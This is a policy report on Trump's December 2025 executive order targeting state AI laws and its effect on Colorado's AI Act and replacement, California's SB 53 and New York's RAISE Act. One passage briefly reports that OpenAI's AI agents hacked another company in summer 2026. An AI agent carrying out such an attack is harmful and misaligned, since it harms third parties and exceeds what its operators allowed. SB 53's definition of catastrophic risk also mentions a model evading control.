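# Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws and its effect on California, New York and Colorado

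## What the order can and cannot do to a state law

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025 to hold back state regulation of AI. He instructed federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws the administration finds onerous, withhold certain federal grants from them, and work towards national rules that would override theirs. Congress had passed no general AI law, so most existing AI rules came from the states. California had enacted more of them since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

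A high-risk AI law, such as the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205 of 2024), governs the use of AI in decisions with serious consequences for individuals, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. A frontier AI law governs the companies that build the most powerful models, and typically makes them publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents to the state. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are frontier AI laws, and Illinois has enacted one too, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. By early December 2026, Colorado had replaced its law with a narrower one, SB 53 was in force, and the RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

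### Why an executive order cannot void a state statute

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks the Constitution, federal laws and treaties above state law. An executive order is none of these. It directs the executive branch in using powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted. Every state AI law therefore remained as enforceable after Trump signed the order as it had been before. The order's closing provisions reflect this limit by requiring agencies to act "consistent with applicable law".

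Only a court, Congress or the state's own legislature can stop a state law from applying. Each of the order's tools puts pressure on one of them. The available legal arguments are mostly of two kinds.

Preemption is the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption, either because the state law conflicts with a federal one or because Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room. A binding agency regulation can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. Preemption always requires some federal law for the state law to conflict with, and there is very little federal law on AI.

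A state law can be challenged under the dormant Commerce Clause even where Congress has not legislated. Courts have long read the Constitution's grant of power to Congress over interstate commerce as also barring states from discriminating against that commerce or unduly burdening it. A law that favours local firms over outsiders nearly always fails. None of the three AI laws does that, so a challenger would generally have to show that the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds the local benefit, which is much harder. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from other states (*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*). The justices declined to strike down the law merely because it had effects outside the state. That precedent weakens the order's complaint that some states "impermissibly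 regulate beyond State borders".

In January 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures held a webinar for its members on the order. Experts at the webinar concluded that the order creates administrative obstacles for states but that litigation over it is likely, Lattof (2026) reported to Colorado's legislature in *Artificial Intelligence*.

### The order's tools, section by section

The order's official text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is three pages long. Sections 3 to 8 contain all of its requirements for agencies and advisers.

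| Section | Required action | Deadline | Laws it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The attorney general sets up a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | All three |
| 4 | The Commerce Department publishes a list of onerous state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | All three |
| 5(a) | Commerce bars listed states from part of the leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Any law on the Commerce list |
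| 5(b) | All agencies consider attaching AI conditions to discretionary grants | None | All three |
| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list appears | Chiefly SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission issues a policy statement on state laws that require changes to truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 | Chiefly the Colorado AI Act |
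| 8 | Two White House advisers draft a preemption proposal for Congress | None | All three |

Section 3 has the broadest wording. The AI Litigation Task Force (the Task Force) may challenge a state AI law as an unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce, as preempted by existing federal regulations, or as "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". Under the last phrase, the attorney general's judgment determines only whether to sue, and a judge still decides the case.

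The Justice Department created the Task Force on 9 January 2026. In a 22 June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, reported one case, in which the department joined a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI had already brought against the Colorado AI Act. Jung counts the case as a win but doubts that the approach will work against many state laws, because each suit can challenge only one law and the challenger has to prove that law unconstitutional. He also expects the department to have a harder time in cases it brings alone, since in Colorado it could rely on a private plaintiff.

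Section 4, the order's central provision, requires the Commerce Department to evaluate state AI laws and identify onerous ones. At a minimum, the evaluation must identify laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

The criterion about truthful outputs fits the Colorado AI Act, at least on the administration's reading. According to the order's preamble, a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force a model to give false results to avoid a disparate impact on a protected group. The order names no other state's law. The disclosure criterion fits the two frontier laws better, since they mainly require publishing and reporting. But it applies only if the required disclosure would be unconstitutional. Many disclosure laws are constitutional,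 and Commerce can't make one unconstitutional by listing it. The RAISE Act was not yet law when Trump signed the order; Governor Kathy Hochul signed it eight days later.

Two of the remaining tools belong to independent commissions. The Federal Communications Commission's deadline depends on the Commerce Department's list. The Federal Trade Commission missed its March deadline, and Colorado had already repealed its law by the time a federal proposal singled out that law in July 2026, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

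Section 8 is the only section aimed at Congress and the only one with exemptions. The advisers' legislative proposal may not call for preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (other than general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. A fourth exemption covers "other topics as shall be determined". The list does not include laws on high-risk or frontier AI. The exemptions apply only to the proposal, so nothing in section 3 stops the Task Force from suing over a child safety law.

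### The missing Commerce evaluation

Some wikis and trackers of state legislation give 11 March 2026 as the date Commerce published its evaluation. That was the deadline, and the likeliest explanation is that someone mistook it for the publication date. Jung wrote on 22 June that Commerce had yet to publish either the evaluation or the broadband notice that depends on it, and linked to an Axios article of 24 April about the missed deadlines. The broadband notice was still missing at the end of September, so it is unlikely that Commerce quietly issued the evaluation over the summer.

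Without the list, no state is formally ineligible for broadband money under section 5(a), and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline has not begun to run. Section 3 still lets the Task Force sue over laws that Commerce has not identified.

On 19 February 2026, Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, both Republicans, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to include their own states' laws in the department's evaluation of state AI laws. They copied the letter to the attorney general. They argued that the Colorado AI Act's duties were vague and technically infeasible, and noted that its start date had been delayed from February to June 2026. They cited an estimate from the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, that the act could lead to the loss of 40,000 jobs by 2030. They also cited Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed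 the act with reservations and had since called for a federal law to supersede state ones.

They objected to the RAISE Act mainly because of its territorial reach. The bill text they quoted covers models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part in New York state", and they argued that this would make New York a de facto national regulator, contrary to the Commerce Clause. They also listed New York City's ordinance on AI in hiring. The letter does not mention California's SB 53, which also regulates frontier developers, and the simplest explanation is that neither signatory represents California. They said that their list was not comprehensive and that states had enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, almost 50 percent more than the year before.

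### How much broadband money is at stake

The grants in section 5(a) come from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, which Congress created in the 2021 infrastructure law with about $42 billion, mostly to build networks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency in charge, later changed the rules to favor the cheapest technology over fiber, and about $21 billion remained after the first round of state plans.

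The AI condition covers only "non-deployment funds", money for purposes other than building networks. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) lists the uses the statute allows: connecting community institutions such as libraries, collecting data and mapping, wiring apartment buildings, encouraging people to subscribe, and anything else NTIA finds necessary to the program's goals. A state's AI laws have no obvious connection to any of these uses. A state that lost money over its AI law could argue that Congress never authorised such a condition. The order itself applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

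Public accounts don't break down the $21 billion by state, but each state's original allocation sets an upper limit on its share. In June 2023 NTIA assigned about $1.86 billion to California, $827 million to Colorado and $665 million to New York. California's network-building grant takes up $1.42 billion, which would leave at most about $440 million exposed to an AI condition. Colorado and New York also have networks to build, so their exposed sums must be smaller than their full allocations. These amounts matter to a state broadband office, but it is not obvious that they would persuade a large state to give up a law it wants to keep.

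So far Commerce has withheld the money from everyone. NTIA was due to release its guidance on non-deployment funds in March, along with the notice on AI laws. Days before the deadline it said it needed more time, and neither document came out. In April Lutnick expected a plan within two months. In June NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer".

On 3 September 2026, NTIA instead opened another round of network building for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. It left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026), which mentions no condition on AI laws. The next day, the agency confirmed that the further guidance would not follow right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). Later that month, six senators from both parties wrote to demand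 the guidance. The new round may also weaken the threat a little, because money spent on building networks leaves the pool to which the AI condition applies.

States without any AI law are waiting just as long as California, Colorado and New York, so the delay does not single out states that regulate AI. However, a legislature weighing a new bill could not know whether passing it would bring a penalty.

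California faced hard federal terms on broadband money in 2026, but they concern telecommunications and did not result from the order. On 31 August NTIA sent the state formal notice of its $1.42 billion grant to connect 270,000 households and businesses. "Condition 50" of the grant terms bars the state from enforcing its own broadband rules, including net neutrality and mandatory low-income plans, for 14 years against any internet provider that takes the money. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, traced the condition to the autumn of 2025, before Trump signed the order.

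California accepted the grant in early November but insisted that it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules and its carrier-of-last-resort rules, which require a phone company to serve everyone in its territory (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Two days after that article, Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that the agency had not changed its position. The dispute does not involve SB 53.

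Section 5(b) could eventually matter more than BEAD because it covers discretionary grants across the government. Agencies may consider making these grants conditional on a state having enacted no conflicting AI law or, if it has one, signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. A state that signed would keep its law but be unable to enforce it for years. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already proposed using federal funds to discourage burdensome state rules, according to Lattof's brief.

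### Only Congress could displace all three laws at once

A federal statute with an express preemption clause could override the Colorado, California and New York laws as soon as it took effect, with no need to prove any of them unconstitutional. In mid-2025, before the order, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to that year's budget bill, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

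The White House tried again in March 2026 with a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". Jung reads this as a change of strategy, from the courts to the legislature, and thinks it is the right one. By the summer, several bills had been proposed. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, Republican of Tennessee, would override state laws that conflict with its own provisions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower draft in June, the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic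 risks themselves.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be the obvious targets of that draft because they regulate frontier developers. The draft leaves alone state laws of general application and laws on how people deploy and use AI after its release, so much of a law like Colorado's would probably survive. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected this compromise as a basis for talks, and the AI company Anthropic argued that courts should read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states.

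Six months after the order, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026) found that state legislators were passing more targeted bills than before while Congress stalled. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described Democrats' fear that Republicans would force a bill through after the election, before the new members arrived. It named the FRONTIER Act, also by Obernolte and Trahan, and a reported bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar as candidates, though the second seemed a long way from a deal.

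On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) put the result at 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concluded that Republicans will be unable to pass preemption for at least two years and that state regulation will survive and probably grow. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that early in 2027 Congress would pass a bill with tougher safety standards and a narrower preemption clause than the FRONTIER Act.

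That forecast may be premature. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over about five Republicans. Trump can also veto bills, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all vote. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats are 12 senators and 34 representatives short. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that the veto gives both sides a reason to settle on a light federal law. Preemption could return as part of such a deal, since the White House has wanted it from Congress all along. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect.

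## Colorado: the law the order named, and its replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024, nineteen months before Trump signed the order. By the time of the order, the state had already postponed the act once and convened a group to redesign it. The Justice Department then joined a lawsuit against the act. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, so the original never took effect. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) objected to both versions.

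### What the 2024 act required

The act covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, housing, loan, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It placed duties on developers, who build such systems, and on deployers, who use them. An employer that bought software to screen job applicants was a deployer, and the software's vendor was a developer.

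Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours a protected group. Marking down women because they are women is differential treatment. A company could also breach its duty without intending to discriminate, because a system that never sees an applicant's sex can still have a differential impact, for example if it marks down everyone with a career gap and most of those people are women.

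Reasonable care is a loose standard, but a company that carried out the act's more specific duties gained a rebuttable presumption of having met the standard. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes these duties. A deployer needed a written risk management policy and an impact assessment covering the system's intended uses, foreseeable discrimination risks, data, known limitations and monitoring. It had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of modifying the system, according to HR Dive. It also had to notify people before using the system on them and explain the decision afterwards. Developers had to document known or foreseeable discrimination risks for deployers.

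Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Under Colorado's consumer protection law, each affected consumer counts as a separate violation, so an employer that failed to notify 100 applicants could have faced up to $2 million in penalties.

### The delays came before the order

When Polis signed the act, he wrote to legislators urging them to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. He objected in particular that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, whereas discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct. Trump made a similar complaint in the order a year and a half later.

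The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Businesses criticised it, and an attempt to amend it stalled in the regular 2025 session. Polis called a special session that August to settle the matter before the deadline, but the competing bills stalled too. Days before the session closed, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the act, proposed postponing it instead, and the legislature moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

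That autumn Polis convened a working group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement. Trump signed the order two months after the group's formation became public, so the order didn't start the negotiations. It also can't have caused the law's earlier delay from February to June.

### Does preventing discrimination make a model less truthful?

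The career gap example shows the administration's objection most clearly. Suppose the screening software predicts how long each applicant will stay in the job, and past records show that people with gaps tended to leave sooner. The software then rejects more women than men. To avoid liability, the vendor might raise women's scores until the rejection rates match. The raised scores would no longer match the predictions based on the data, and in that sense the law would have pushed the vendor to make a model give false results.

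The usual reply is that the act governed decisions about people, not the truth of outputs, and a decision to reject someone is neither true nor false. The employer could also reduce the disparity without falsifying any score, by lowering its cut-off, ignoring career gaps or having a person review borderline cases. The act also covered only "unlawful" impact. Employment law has long let employers defend a practice that disadvantages one group if it is job-related and necessary to the business, so an employer with a good predictor would probably have had a defence.

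The data may also misrepresent the applicants. If past managers promoted men more readily, software trained on their decisions will reproduce that preference and predict applicants' ability badly. Correcting that bias can make the software more accurate. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, made a similar point when it rejected the FTC's premise that removing bias reduces accuracy.

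This reply only partly answers the objection. Where groups really differ on the outcome a system predicts, equalising their selection rates makes the system somewhat less accurate. The act didn't require equal rates, but a cautious company might have aimed for them anyway. So the objection is wrong about what the act required but has some force as a prediction about incentives.

### The FTC's proposed policy statement

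On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2-0 to publish for comment a draft of the policy statement required by the order. The draft still cited the repealed Colorado provision. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) wrote that Colorado's act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" to advance the state's ideological objectives.

The commission's theory rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Consumers expect an AI system to pursue accuracy or whatever goal they give it. A company that quietly steers the system towards another goal may deceive them, even if it does so to comply with state law. The FTC therefore infers that such a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

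According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC acknowledges Colorado's changes to the law in its draft but maintains that "the new version poses many of the same concerns". The law firm Spencer Fane explains that the FTC still objects because SB 26-189 would expose AI companies to liability for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products.

This preemption argument is weak. In a passage of the draft reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC concedes that a company may be able to avoid deception by being open about its model's aims. A vendor could then tune its hiring software to avoid discrimination, tell its customers so, and comply with both laws. The International Center for Law & Economics told the commission that state AI laws generally do not make it impossible to comply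 with the FTC Act. The FTC can still argue that laws like Colorado's frustrate the purpose of Section 5, but a policy statement does not bind a court, and states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the FTC Act for decades.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the commission to withdraw its draft statement altogether. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant whom Sequeira interviewed, expected the statement to work through "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". Comments closed on 31 July, and no final version had appeared by early December.

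### xAI v. Weiser

On 9 April 2026, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court in Denver to block the act before it took effect. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) groups the company's claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, vagueness and equal protection.

In its first claim, on free speech, xAI argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to match the state's views, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). xAI also alleged that the law discriminated by viewpoint and burdened the speech of Grok's users.

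Courts protect some choices about what a computer system displays. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's curation of its main feed as expression. Grok's answer to a political question may well deserve similar protection. A score that helps an employer reject an applicant looks much more like conduct, which discrimination law has always regulated. The ACLU (2026) made a similar distinction in its comments to the FTC, noting that the First Amendment protects some uses of AI models but not others.

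Grok would have counted as high-risk only when it made or substantially shaped a consequential decision, so most of its conversations would have fallen outside the act. xAI's best answer is probably that it trains one model for every purpose, so a change made for employers could affect what the model tells everyone else. To win with that argument, xAI would have needed evidence that compliance required retraining the model and that employers could not handle it themselves.

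xAI's other claims looked less promising. The Supreme Court's 2023 pork ruling was an obstacle to the Commerce Clause argument. To argue vagueness, xAI could point to phrases such as "substantial factor", which the attorney general had not yet written rules to clarify. But courts tolerate more imprecision in business regulations with civil penalties than in criminal laws, and companies have long been subject to duties of "reasonable care" under negligence law.

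On 24 April, the Justice Department moved to join the case with its own complaint, which relied only on equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). The court granted the motion. The department argued that some disparities between groups are inevitable, so companies facing liability would adjust their systems by race or sex to remove them. "Demographic calibration," in the words of Gibson's (2026) summary of *xAI v. Weiser*, would then become the standard for compliance.

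This was a more serious argument than the one about truthful outputs. The Supreme Court has grown more hostile to race-conscious decisions, and in 2023 struck down racial preferences in university admissions. The department also had a convenient target in the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which exempted the use of AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. A court could have struck out that exemption and left the rest of the act in force. The attack on liability for disparate impact was more ambitious. Federal employment law has imposed such liability since 1971, and the Supreme Court upheld it in housing cases in 2015, while warning that it must not lead to quotas.

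No judge ruled on any of this. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI for the time being, and the parties asked the court to suspend the case because the legislature might soon replace the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April. Under his order, the state can't investigate or penalise alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. A preliminary injunction would block enforcement while the case continues. xAI is to request one after the state finishes its rules.

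The repeal did not end the suit. Chung's order had already provided for rules under "any legislation that may replace or amend SB24-205" (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026). Gibson listed the case as ongoing on 1 June, and Mills (2026) still described it that way in October in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The administration can fairly say it helped secure a pause, but it has not won a ruling that Colorado's law was unconstitutional.

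### What SB 26-189 drops and keeps

Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026. The Senate passed it on 7 May and the House on 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The four lead sponsors were Democratic leaders of the two chambers, and at least seven Republican senators cosponsored the bill. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the original act over the summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

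The new law drops the separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and instead states that existing laws, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, apply when companies use automated tools. Deployers no longer need a risk management policy, impact assessments or annual reviews. The new law also removes legal services from the list of covered decisions.

The law became broader in one respect. It applies to "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking. This can include an old-fashioned scoring formula, whether or not it is considered AI. But the output must "materially influence" the decision, which excludes trivial and clerical uses.

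If a tool contributes to unlawful discrimination, a court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to their responsibility. A developer isn't liable for a use it did not intend, and neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. The attorney general still enforces the law, and the maximum penalty remains $20,000 per violation. A company normally gets 60 days to fix a problem first, unless it violated the law knowingly or repeatedly.

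### A rejected job applicant under both laws

Suppose a woman applies for a warehouse job in Denver. The employer's software gives her a low score, partly because her file wrongly shows a three-year gap in her work history, and the employer rejects her.

| Stage | Colorado AI Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the employer uses the software | The vendor documents discrimination risks. The employer adopts a risk policy and assesses the software's impact. | The vendor documents intended uses, types of training data and limitations. The employer needs no assessment. |
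| When she applies | The employer tells her the software's purpose, the nature of the decision and any right to opt out of profiling. | The employer tells her that it uses the software and how to learn more. A prominent public notice is enough. |
| After the rejection | She gets an explanation, a chance to correct her data and an appeal, with human review where feasible. | She gets a plain-language account of the software's role and can seek her data, a correction and human review. |
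| If the software unlawfully disadvantages women | The attorney general can penalise the employer or vendor for failing to use reasonable care. | Existing discrimination law applies. |

Under either law, she could have the false gap corrected. SB 26-189 doesn't let her correct the score, because the right to correct excludes opinions, predictions and scores (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). She can still ask a person to reconsider the rejection.

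If the gap is real because she spent three years raising children, her file has no error to correct. She also can't tell from her own rejection whether the software turns away women more often than men, because that pattern shows up only across many applicants. Under the 2024 act, the employer was supposed to check for it in a yearly assessment. SB 26-189 doesn't require the employer to check, though the employer is still liable if someone proves unlawful discrimination.

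This is the most important protection that the rewrite removed. In October, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, asked the attorney general to strengthen the rewritten law through tougher rules.

The sponsors defended the bill by arguing that people need to know why a company turned them down and be able to correct mistakes. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* quotes their claim that the bill "strikes an appropriate balance" between consumers and business. Rodriguez conceded to CBS News (2026) that his 2024 law had been "pretty aggressive". The sponsors' argument answers the first version of the warehouse case well, but not the second.

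### How much of the rewrite Washington caused

The timing and content of the replacement are evidence for federal influence. The legislature acted within weeks of the Justice Department's intervention and removed the duty that the order had attacked. The lawsuit may also have weakened the position of the consumer advocates in the working group, because without a deal Colorado would have had to defend the old act against the federal government.

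But Polis had criticised the same duty in 2024, businesses had lobbied against the act ever since, and legislators had tried to amend it twice in 2025. According to Mondaq's summary, the working group's proposal already had the new law's basic design, with notices after adverse outcomes and rules from the attorney general. The parties said they were pausing the lawsuit because the act was likely to be replaced, so the pause looks more like a result of the rewrite than a cause of it. Legislators also had ordinary reasons to hurry in May, because the session was ending and the act was due to take effect on 30 June.

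Colorado's officials also did not act as if they were giving in. Weiser threatened to sue over the order and led a letter from state attorneys general opposing federal preemption, as Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* reported. If legislators hoped to satisfy Washington, the FTC's draft showed within two months that they had failed. Colorado would probably have narrowed or postponed the act in 2026 even without the order. Federal pressure may have made agreement easier, but there is little sign that it determined the direction of the changes.

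### The rules still to come

SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules before then. Weiser's office filed a draft on 11 August, revised it on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The rules also cover a separate new law on chatbot safety.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date companies must comply with them. The state had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind the state later. The start date had not changed when Zweifel-Keegan wrote on 20 November, and the final rules appear not to have been issued yet.

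Once they are out, xAI can ask for its injunction. In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the suit could still delay the new law. But xAI would first have to rewrite much of its complaint, because the duty it mainly challenges no longer exists.

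## California: SB 53 stays in force

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order. California has not repealed or delayed the law. By early December 2026 no court had blocked it, and neither the Justice Department nor any company appears to have sued over it. The law's hardest test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company. State officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

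### What the law requires

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt, after Newsom vetoed his SB 1047 in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In SB 53, Wiener kept mainly the duties to publish and report. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter-touch law whose details companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

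The law applies to developers of frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties.

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish material changes within 30 days |
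| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

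The framework must explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft and whether it uses outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

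Under SB 53, each company chooses its own thresholds, and the law itself sets no safety standard. The company must then follow what it published, and the attorney general can penalise it if it doesn't.

The transparency report covers basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain in general terms what they removed.

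SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, but only those whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. Legislators removed contractors from this protection late in the process, according to a California Assembly analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported critics' complaint that the late amendments left too few people covered.

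The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it, and only from large developers. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

### Using a federal standard to comply

SB 53 lets a developer satisfy the state's incident reporting rules by following a federal standard. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. The developer must first declare that it intends to follow the designated standard. If it then falls short of that standard, it also violates SB 53.

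This provision covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports. California also decides which federal standards qualify, a decision that preemption would take away from the state. It doesn't appear to have designated any so far.

### From the leaked draft to the signed order

A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 described SB 53 as a burdensome disclosure regime based on speculation that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The signed order dropped that passage and named only Colorado's law. It's unclear why, but the change had no legal effect, since the Task Force can sue over laws the order doesn't mention.

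Two parts of the signed order could still apply to SB 53. One is the compelled-disclosure criterion in the Commerce Department's evaluation of state laws. The other is section 6, under which a disclosure standard from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would preempt conflicting state laws.

The day after Trump signed the order, FCC chair Brendan Carr said the agency would begin a proceeding on that standard (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). The agency does not appear to have begun one, and it has no deadline without the Commerce list.

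This proceeding is separate from the FCC's September 2025 inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks, in which the agency asked whether state AI laws were among those obstacles. Some companies urged it to preempt such laws under section 253 of the Communications Act, according to PYMNTS. Section 253 overrides state rules that effectively prohibit a company from offering telecommunications services, which a requirement to publish an AI safety framework does not do.

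California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 22 other attorneys general, including Republicans from Tennessee and Utah, made this argument to the FCC in December 2025. They wrote that their states' AI laws were not "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, as quoted in Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. EPIC (2026) and two other advocacy groups also told the agency that Congress had given it no power to preempt state AI rules.

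They are probably right. Congress gave the FCC authority over communication by wire and radio. People usually use AI models over the internet, but they also bank over the internet, and the FCC does not regulate banking. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the agency could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules when it had disclaimed its own power to regulate that area. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. An FCC standard for AI models would therefore be unlikely to survive a lawsuit unless Congress first expanded the agency's authority.

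### Does SB 53 compel speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. SB 53 requires companies both to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products and to express opinions on contested subjects. Courts usually uphold the first kind of requirement but are much stricter about the second.

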